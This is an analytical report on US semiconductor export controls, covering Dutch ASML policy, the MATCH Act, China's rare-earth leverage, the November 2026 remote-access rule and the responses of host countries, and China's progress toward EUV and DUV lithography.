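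In the interviews, one American official called the FDPR a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. Officials gave two main reasons for waiting. Some feared that foreign toolmakers would design American components out of their products, which would weaken American control later. More often, officials said that Biden had promised to repair relations with allies and that they valued voluntary cooperation. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Several thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster.

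Dylan argues that Washington did not fear Dutch retaliation because it would have hurt the Dutch too. Withholding EUV machines would have harmed the United States, but it would also have wrecked ASML's business, and Washington could then have escalated in finance or security. Dylan concludes that a country has leverage only if it controls something the stronger power cannot easily replace, would lose less than the stronger power if supply stopped, and could withstand the stronger power's response. The Dutch met only the first condition.

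These findings need some caution. They come from a preview of a forthcoming paper by a single author, who spent a few weeks on the research and does not say how many people took part, so the sample is probably small. Former officials may also prefer to remember restraint as generosity, and all the American interviewees were describing an administration unusually committed to its allies.

The American rule of October 2023 tested whether Dutch consent was necessary, because Washington did not wait for the Dutch to agree. Dylan points out that American pressure may even have helped the Dutch, because they could tell China that they had been coerced. The matching Dutch rule is good evidence that a supplier country will go along when the demand is narrow and its government is already partly persuaded.

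The delay in 2023 is harder to interpret. The officials who regretted waiting believe that China might have received far fewer machines if Washington had used the FDPR at the start. On that view, China got the extra machines because Washington sought consent first. But a Dutch government that shared the American aim would have had no reason to license the shipments, so they may also have happened because the Dutch complied without being convinced. Both explanations are probably partly right. The officials could have imposed this one rule without Dutch consent, but they thought they would need Dutch goodwill for other things.

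### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would set a deadline for the Netherlands, Japan and other allied supplier countries to match American controls or face American jurisdiction.

The House bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* would ban all immersion DUV exports to China. It would also deny nearly all equipment, spare parts and technical support to the plants and subsidiaries of five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei). The Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent rules with allies before expanding the FDPR.

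The Senate bill allows an extension of up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If diplomacy has failed by then and further delay would materially harm American national security, the department must impose the restrictions itself. An ally could therefore use negotiations to delay the rule for about eight months, but not indefinitely.

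The servicing ban would affect machines that ASML has already sold. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would come late for them. But without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese plants would start to fall within 12–18 months.

Such a ban would also depend more on Dutch cooperation than a ban on sales does. A lithography machine is large and crosses a border once, whereas maintaining it takes engineers, software and small parts over many years. The existing American rule on services applies only to American people and companies, so it does not cover a Dutch engineer employed in China. The FDPR could cover the parts and software that the engineer uses, but American officials would have trouble finding out about advice given in person unless ASML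 or the Dutch government helped them.

ASML has a lot to lose, though less than it would have had two years ago. China provided 29.1% of its sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says that lost service revenue is usually estimated at $1–1.5 billion, but that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk.

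The Dutch government has publicly opposed the bill. Its foreign ministry called the extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable" in November 2026. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill. A week later in Paris, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters. Beside him, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure.

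On 30 November EU trade ministers raised the matter with the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Afterwards the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", The Straits Times reported in *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He objected to the legitimacy of Washington's claim to decide for Europe, but did not dispute the aim of keeping dangerous technology from misuse.

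Europe's response if the bill passed is less clear. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that the EU would "have a response" if European companies suffered and that all its instruments remained available, but also that France would not react impulsively. His Dutch counterpart, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, wanted a joint European response. The condition for leverage that the Dutch most clearly failed to meet in 2023 was the ability to withstand American escalation, and a bloc of 27 countries could do that much better than the Netherlands alone. But none of these ministers threatened to withhold EUV machines, and the Dutch were putting their effort into lobbying Washington, which suggests that these governments expected the law to bind them.

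The lobbying had not worked by early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence authorization act. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress had yet to release or pass the final text, but it has passed such an act every year for half a century. Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which left him little time to change it.

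The timing depended more on American politics than on Dutch conduct. The bills on chip technology had stalled for over a year until a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive revived them. The Trump administration had been reluctant to tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking tools, according to ChinaTalk, and in January 2026 it relaxed the controls on some AI chips. Biden's officials had attributed their restraint to their commitment to allies. That commitment had largely gone, yet Washington still did not use its leverage over allies until Congress moved to use it.

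### What can China do to the suppliers?

Countries can withhold a machine from China without its agreement, but China can retaliate economically. It dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that many high-tech products need, and of other materials such as gallium and germanium. It has also built up the legal powers to use this dominance as leverage. CSIS counts at least five new Chinese laws on economic security since 2020. Recent changes let Beijing blacklist foreign companies and apply its export controls abroad, powers that most American allies lack or have only in part.

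The United States has already given up one export control rule, at least for now. On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Without it, a blacklisted firm can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. Six weeks later the department suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), mentions no bargain, but the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the suspension as an exchange for Beijing suspending its restrictions on rare earths. The firm's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that the department renewed the suspension in November 2026 as the trade truce continued. China likewise extended its pause on controls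 on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

This exchange shows that a country targeted by the controls can bargain over how far they extend. It doesn't show that China could have the main controls removed, since the Affiliates Rule only added to them and EUV machines remained unavailable. Each side has in effect kept its restrictions and agreed not to use them for a few months at a time. The suspension expires automatically unless the department renews it.

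The MATCH Act would make such bargains harder. The House bill would by law cover all subsidiaries of the five named companies, so a president could no longer offer to exempt them. Supporters could say this makes the controls more credible, because China would gain nothing by threatening the president. The opinion piece by amuse on X argues that Congress would instead weaken its own negotiator by deciding in advance what he may concede.

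In July 2026 the EU put 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies on a sanctions list for allegedly helping Russia's war in Ukraine. China responded the next day by banning exports of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations (AP, 2026). One of these was Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company in ASML's supply chain that makes specialised coatings.

Sindlhauser depended almost entirely on China for rare earths and could have closed within months. On 14 October Bloomberg reported that the EU was negotiating an exchange: it would lift restrictions on an unnamed Chinese company, and China would then release Sindlhauser. *欧盟找上中方* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives the fullest account of that report. On 26 November the EU removed the Chinese company Yusha Group from its Russia-related list. Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list*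 (2026) reports that Beijing was reviewing requests from European companies to leave its own list. Neither government named Sindlhauser that day, so the link to the reported exchange is an inference, but the timing fits and the EU was expected to move first.

Europe made a concession on Russia but none on chips. The way China found the company matters for compute. China's export-licensing system requires foreign buyers of rare earths to identify their customers, explain how they will use the material, and send photographs of the finished product. European officials believe that these filings revealed the link between a little-known Bavarian firm and ASML. China, the country being denied chip technology, thus benefited from what Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", the ability to watch what passes through a hub. The German government had no comparable information about its own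 companies.

Some officials worried that the exchange would lead other companies to ask for the same help and leave Sindlhauser with less urgency to find suppliers outside China. The EU had already made a similar retreat. *EU to Seek Carve-Out for Banned China Chips to Shield Auto Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that the European Commission would propose temporarily lifting sanctions on a Chinese chip supplier after carmakers warned of shortages. Each concession was small, but Beijing can learn from them which kinds of pressure work.

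If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law. China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML would probably still worry more about the American penalty, given how much of its technology is American. But the Dutch government would have to deal with any Chinese retaliation against other Dutch companies over an American rule that it had opposed and could not amend.

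### Washington's own exceptions

The United States asks its allies to give up sales to China for the sake of security, so its own sales affect how they judge the request. In January 2026 it relaxed the rule for some of its most valuable exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker AI chips. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence to sell these chips to China. They would now judge each application on its merits if the exporter met certain conditions:

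- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, so that excluded organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

For China this was a first, limited form of conditional access. The conditions mostly protect American supply and limit who uses the chips. None requires China to adopt AI safety rules or admit international inspectors. Nvidia was also to give the US government a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+, which makes the arrangement look partly commercial. By its latest earnings call, in late 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. Another measure attached to the defence act, the AI Overwatch Act,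 would restrict such sales by law.

Selling China chips while banning sales of chipmaking tools can be a consistent policy for a government that wants to keep China dependent. A Chinese company that buys an H200 will need another American chip in a few years, but one that buys a lithography machine can make its own chips for as long as the machine runs. The policy is a problem for the allies, though, because Nvidia, an American company, would keep its Chinese sales while ASML, a Dutch one, would lose them. Two European lawmakers, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, have argued that such selective enforcement could erode Europe's trust in American leadership on technology.

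ASML would still be subject to the FDPR if trust were lost, but a Dutch government would find it harder to defend a matching rule in parliament, which already wants to stop the MATCH Act. Without a matching rule, the United States would have to police ASML's exports, spare parts and engineers largely by itself.

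## Do countries that buy and host AI chips comply without having agreed?

The Dutch government could at least offer Washington a matching rule. Host countries have no supply to withhold, but their officials control access to the data centres where the chips end up.

The United States has twice written rules for countries that buy and host AI chips on its own authority. It dropped the first, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, before enforcing it. The second took effect on 19 November 2026, so there are only a few weeks of evidence on how these countries respond to it.

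### The AI Diffusion Rule

American chip rules measure computing capacity in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. TPP describes how fast a chip can work, whether or not anyone is using it. A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

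In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. As the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains, it required a licence to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world. It also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exceptions to the licence requirement then created three tiers of country:

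- The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that for certain transactions the buyer had to certify that it would not pass on the chips, or rented access to them, outside the tier. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the American government had to receive the certificate in advance.
- The middle tier was most of the world. Each country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A copy of the Hogan Lovells alert on JD Supra describes an exception for small buyers, up to a yearly limit, and a separate authorisation for approved data centres.
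- The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could expect a refusal.

Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were in the middle tier. So were 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, although the EU is a single market. A middle-tier government could reasonably object that another country's ministry had capped its whole AI industry but not that of a neighbour with similar laws.

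In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, says the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The Commerce Department cited the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with countries in the second tier.

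It is unclear from the decision alone which protest mattered more, because companies and foreign governments wanted the same thing. The new president may also have wanted to undo his predecessor's work. The rule of November 2026 is more informative, because by then companies and host governments wanted partly different things. It put new licence requirements on five host countries but exempted companies headquartered in the United States. That suggests industry had more influence than host governments, although officials may simply have thought American companies less likely to divert chips. Industry did not get everything it wanted either, since Nvidia now needs licences for many sales that previously required none.

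Foreign objections may still have helped end the tiers. The new rule has no national caps, and many middle-tier countries, including Poland, are not on its list. But Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, which are on the list, sought talks or clarification from Washington only after the announcement, so they apparently had no say in the replacement despite the earlier protests.

The November rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers. Morrison Foerster points out that the United States kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It therefore still claims authority over the chips wherever they go.

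### Renting chips instead of importing them

A Chinese company that cannot import an AI chip may be able to use one in another country. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its offices abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended.

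It was less clear whether a Malaysian company could import the chips itself and rent their computing power to a Chinese customer over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Under that advice, a Chinese customer could rent computing power from chips it was barred from buying.

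According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh reports these figures from Nikkei Asia in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These projections depend on guesses about how many chips China makes and how many it obtains illegally. If the first figure is right, ending all remote access would leave China with three-quarters of its computing capacity, which would slow its AI companies but not stop them.

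Estimates of diverted chips are even less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

Sales records do little to narrow the range, because they mainly show where customers receive their invoices. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of its chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a digest of news reports. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says that most of the chips billed there go straight to buyers elsewhere without entering the country.

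Chinese companies' models are another clue. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Even if he is right, the companies could have either used smuggled chips or rented chips in other countries. Customs officers might find a smuggled chip, but a rented chip crosses the host country's border only once, when its owner imports it.

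### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect only when the Federal Register published it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* dates publication to 19 November. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, while most news reports date the rule to 16 November. ("Super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

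The first restriction in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

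The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at 750 H100s or H200s. The two chips calculate at the same speed, and an earlier US Bureau of Industry and Security rule places the H200 below 21,000 TPP, which is consistent with this conversion. The limit would equal only a few hundred of the newer B300s.

A cluster of this size could do at most 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it would need more than four years of continuous use to reach 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights. Chinese customers can still rent enough computing for ordinary business or to run existing models on a modest scale, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

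Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The control still applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit needs American permission.

The second restriction requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which are described in the rule as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sales are reported as required. An American company could therefore import chips for its data centre in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor in the same city would have to apply for one.

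The exemption may be worth less than it appears. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) reports that, a few days after the announcement, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. A host country could then face a licence requirement for its own companies while American companies have a new reason to build at home.

The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, under which exports need a licence unless only certain preapproved organisations are involved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Commerce Department had announced an easing of controls on the UAE in July. A host country may therefore be able to get special treatment, but the US government still chooses the buyers under the exception.

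In the rule, the Commerce Department also threatens governments. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the American export control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. Trager and colleagues proposed similar trade sanctions to enforce standards that many countries had agreed on, but under this rule the United States alone sets the standard and judges who has broken it.

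American officials also claim that part of the rule was already in force. According to Holland & Knight, the department's view is that the 2023 control always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half the computing power. Companies that read the control more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". But WilmerHale note that officials had lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently because they thought they lacked the authority to control it. The press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement within the government.

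This could weaken the incentive to comply, because a data-centre operator who followed the earlier advice may now learn that it broke the law.

### How did the five governments respond?

Singapore offered the most help. Wong said on 17 November that his government tracks how data centres in Singapore use these chips and could help the United States check companies there. He also said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against businesses that use its territory to get around them. He thought the country could manage the loss of trade passing through it and was more concerned about local companies' access to chips. The same day, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

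Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to comply with the American rule. He planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the requirements were clear, and to ask Washington about licences and services to third parties. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres were illegally re-exporting chips, and he wanted to see shipping manifests before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use.

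Indonesia's first response was more defensive. Its communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said that the country's use of AI chips breaks no international law and described Indonesia as both nonaligned and a friend of the United States (The Jakarta Post, *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, 2026). The next day, the government offered "technical dialogue" in a statement to CNA (*US AI chip export curbs*).

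By 27 November Meutya had a plan of three steps, which the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos set out in *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026):

1. Ministries and agencies would agree on a common position.
2. The government would strengthen law enforcement and ask data centres to check who their customers are and what they use the computing for.
3. Officials would talk to Washington about how licensing will work, so that Indonesian companies that follow the rules can keep buying chips.

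Four days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that the United States was ready to cooperate with Indonesia on secure AI exports.

Less is known about what the other two governments, Brazil's and Thailand's, think of the rule. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026), an article by the paper's automated newsroom, found no statement from Brazil's government in the first day or so. Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion of data-centre investment by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*, so it has an obvious interest in continued supply, but that doesn't show what its government thinks of the rule.

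### Is this consent?

The responses look mostly like acquiescence. The governments of Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia asked what the rule required and how their companies could keep getting chips, but did not defend it as justified or claim to have bargained for it. They also had good reasons to avoid a quarrel. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (£71.5 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, and shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement.

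Singapore comes closest to consent. In February 2025, long before the rule, its police and customs service began investigating suspected false declarations in server purchases. Wong's reason for cooperating was domestic too, as he wants to protect Singapore's reputation as a trusted business hub. His government seems to agree that nobody should use Singapore to cheat, but that doesn't mean it thinks a Singaporean data centre should need an American licence.

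Indonesia may be moving from acquiescence towards a bargain. If it accepted customer checks in return for predictable licences, it would have agreed to terms it helped to set. But it would have entered the negotiation only after losing the access it already had, so Indonesians might see the agreement as a concession to a threat. In an editorial, the Jakarta Post worries that the country could become "collateral damage" in a contest between the United States and China. A minister who signed an agreement would have to answer that concern.

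Governments also state their opinions through votes at the United Nations. Since 2021 China has sponsored General Assembly resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, against security controls that unduly restrict civilian trade. A government that votes for one publicly supports the principle that China invokes against export controls. If it then tells its companies to follow American rules, it probably complies for reasons other than agreement.

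But these votes are weak evidence about chips, because they bind nobody and governments lose little by casting them. A government might vote yes to please Beijing, or because it objects to controls on some other technology. A no vote would not show acceptance of American licences either, since a government can support export controls in general and still want to set its own. Ministers' instructions to data-centre operators are better evidence of how the rule will work, though they show less about whether the ministers think it is fair.

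### Where does enforcement need local help?

Suppliers can get some information without help from the host government. Under the November rule, an exporter must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers and whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of a restricted use and needs a licence for the sale. A data centre that wants new chips therefore has to answer, even if its government objects. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters should keep the information on file.

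This pressure works only while the data centre's operator wants more chips, and it produces only the operator's own account of its customers. To check that account, investigators may need company registers, customs files, electricity records or a site inspection, and the host government controls access to most of these. Malaysia's planned disclosures would help, because operators that had to declare both their processors and their power use would find it harder to hide a large cluster. Chips that report their own location might also help, but they wouldn't show who was renting them.

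One current investigation shows how much enforcement depends on local authorities. American investigators want to know whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company and Nvidia customer, helped to get around the export controls, which it denies. In June 2025 Singapore worked with the United States on an end-use check at the company's premises, and Malaysia is investigating the company's Malaysian unit.

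The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked Indonesian police to help trace the company's Nvidia chips. Accounts of what followed conflict. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) cites a Straits Times report that police searched the company's local office earlier in 2026 and found server racks but no AI processors. The police say they received the request but have not carried out any searches. Either way, the Indonesian police had to decide whether to search the office, because the FBI could not do so alone.

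Inspectors making an end-use check can confirm that a server is in the room that day, but they need the operator's records to learn who has been using it, and they may have to return to make sure it is still there. Singapore can offer such visits fairly easily because only about 1% of Nvidia's chips are in use there. But most of the chips that Nvidia records as sold to Singapore never pass through Singapore's ports, so customs officers and inspectors there can't find them. Tracing those chips requires help from the countries where they arrived.

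Prosecution usually depends on local law as well. Singapore can charge someone with making a false declaration to its own authorities, but Wong has ruled out enforcing American export controls as such. Johari has asked for manifests, so the United States may have to share its evidence before Malaysia will act, which could be difficult if the evidence comes from intelligence. Hosts are not responsible for every delay. Singh reports criticism of the Commerce Department for failing to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which it could have done without asking any Asian government.

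A government that acquiesces can meet every formal request and still assign only two junior officials to look for evasion. US officials would find it hard to tell this from a serious search that found nothing. The threat to punish countries that tolerate evasion gives governments a reason to appear active, but it may also make them less willing to report the evasion they find, since their reports could be used against them.

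## How close is China to making AI chips without foreign suppliers?

Host countries follow American chip rules partly because nobody outside the supplier group sells comparable chips in quantity. China is the country most likely to change that, first by supplying itself and perhaps later by exporting. Its progress is also the best available test of whether a country cut off from supply would need many years to build a substitute.

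News about Chinese chips often runs together three stages of development. A laboratory demonstration shows that something can work at all. In trial production, a factory makes small numbers to find the faults. Volume production means steady output at a yield that the maker can afford. By late 2026 China had got to different stages at different chokepoints:

| | Laboratory demonstration | Trial production | Volume production |
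|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | A prototype that makes light | None | None |
| Immersion DUV machines | Yes | A few machines in Chinese plants | None |
| Advanced logic chips | Yes | 5-nanometre class, with its extent disputed | 7-nanometre class, on ASML machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | CXMT's HBM3E | None confirmed |

### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype EUV machine. The team finished it in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to Asia Times. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* still listed the machine's first exposed wafer as a milestone to watch for.

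Huawei coordinates China's EUV program, which reportedly has more than 3,000 researchers. They have no ASML EUV machine to take apart, because nobody has ever sold one to China (Modern Diplomacy, *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*). They salvage parts from older machines and buy others through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), the parts of a DUV machine that carry wafers, damp vibration and control temperature can also serve in an EUV machine, but the optics cannot, because EUV needs mirrors instead of lenses.

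According to the survey, it is highly likely that the team has made some EUV light, but industry observers have seen no independent proof. Some observers cited in the survey are more optimistic. They believe that a prototype was complete almost two years earlier, and that the toolmaker SiCarrier has since spent a year combining it with other Chinese tools to make a full production process. If they are right, China could have a working machine before 2030.

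Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, expects it to take much longer. In The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade*, he accepts that China could demonstrate an EUV system once, but thinks a system for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within ten years. He notes that Nikon and Canon, which used to dominate lithography, never mastered EUV. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years", though he spoke before the prototype became public and has a commercial interest in the matter.

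The main disagreement is about how far China can shorten the learning process. American Affairs says former ASML engineers and AI design tools could help the Chinese team avoid some of the mistakes ASML made over decades. Ahn thinks the hardest knowledge, such as how to control stray particles inside the machine, comes only from long use. The survey partly supports his view, as it identifies no substitute for experience in a working factory. That would make the later dates more likely, because China cannot get factory experience with EUV until it has a machine good enough to put in a factory.

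### What did the news of autumn 2026 add?

Two Chinese startups have announced EUV light sources, but neither has a machine that can print chips. In October, Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype with a claimed 90% of its components made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it is three to five years from mass production. In November, EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million to develop its own source. Its founder says the prototype is already good enough for finding defects in chips and for developing the light-sensitive coatings that EUV requires, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (iXBT, 2026).

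According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东* (2026), Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed at a press round table in late September that China was developing EUV equipment, but he gave no date. He said that Chinese makers of advanced chips still relied on DUV.

There are good reasons to discount such announcements. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that Chinese companies, universities and local governments exaggerate their progress because good news brings them money and attention from Beijing. Ahn told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that the publicity may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. He added that China claimed to have an advanced DUV machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

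These reasons apply less well to the Shenzhen prototype, which its builders tried to keep secret. The startups advertise because they need investors, while the state funds the Shenzhen program and has a motive to hide both its failures and its successes. News reports may therefore overstate what the startups have done and miss progress in Shenzhen.

### What remains after EUV light?

A light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and China's sources need to be much stronger. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, a laser-assisted electrical discharge. Everything else being equal, a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as ASML's to give the coating on a wafer the dose of light it needs, which is too slow to make chips economically.

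Another team, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, makes EUV light by firing a solid-state laser at tin. The process converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, while commercial use requires roughly 5.5%. A low conversion rate requires a more powerful laser, which adds cost and heat.

The machine then directs the light to the wafer with mirrors, each of which absorbs some of it. If ten mirrors each reflected 70% of the light, for example, less than 3% would reach the wafer. The mirrors must also be smooth enough and shaped precisely enough to keep the pattern sharp. Copying Zeiss's mirrors is one of the program's biggest hurdles, according to TechRepublic.

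Alignment is a separate problem. Each new layer has to line up with the one below it to within a few nanometres, while the wafer moves at speed and the parts around it heat up and expand. American Affairs explains that engineers must divide the permitted error among the moving stages, the optics and other parts, then measure and correct for drift continually. Otherwise, a small fluctuation in the light source can spoil the alignment. The survey identifies this integration work as ASML's main advantage and the area where its former engineers could help China most.

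Uptime, the share of time the machine is able to run, depends heavily on keeping the mirrors clean. Each time the laser hits a tin droplet, it scatters debris that dirties them. EUVIC protects them with a flow of hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes. Li names power and long-term stability as the main problems for Langdao Silex's source.

A reliable machine would still need supplies that few companies make. The masks that carry the chip pattern must be almost free of defects and need thin protective covers that survive intense EUV light. The tools that draw these patterns on the masks come mainly from Intel-owned IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare, and American Affairs finds no Chinese company with a proven equivalent. Even with these supplies, so few particles of EUV light reach each feature that chance variation can leave gaps in the finest lines or bridges between them. Chipmakers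 reduce these faults by improving the coating and etching, which takes a lot of trial and error on real wafers.

### Chinese DUV machines

China is closer to making its own immersion DUV machines. Tom's Hardware reports that a state-owned company, Aishengna, has begun low-volume production, with around 5 machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML*, drawing on the Financial Times, puts the plan at 12 machines by the end of 2026. Twelve machines would be under a tenth of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML deploys in a typical year.

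Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to Huawei, helped design a lithography machine that SMIC has tested since September 2025. Huawei is also testing the machine on its own production lines, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The machine prints 28-nanometre features in one exposure and can reportedly reach 7 nanometres by repeating exposures. The Financial Times compared it to a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

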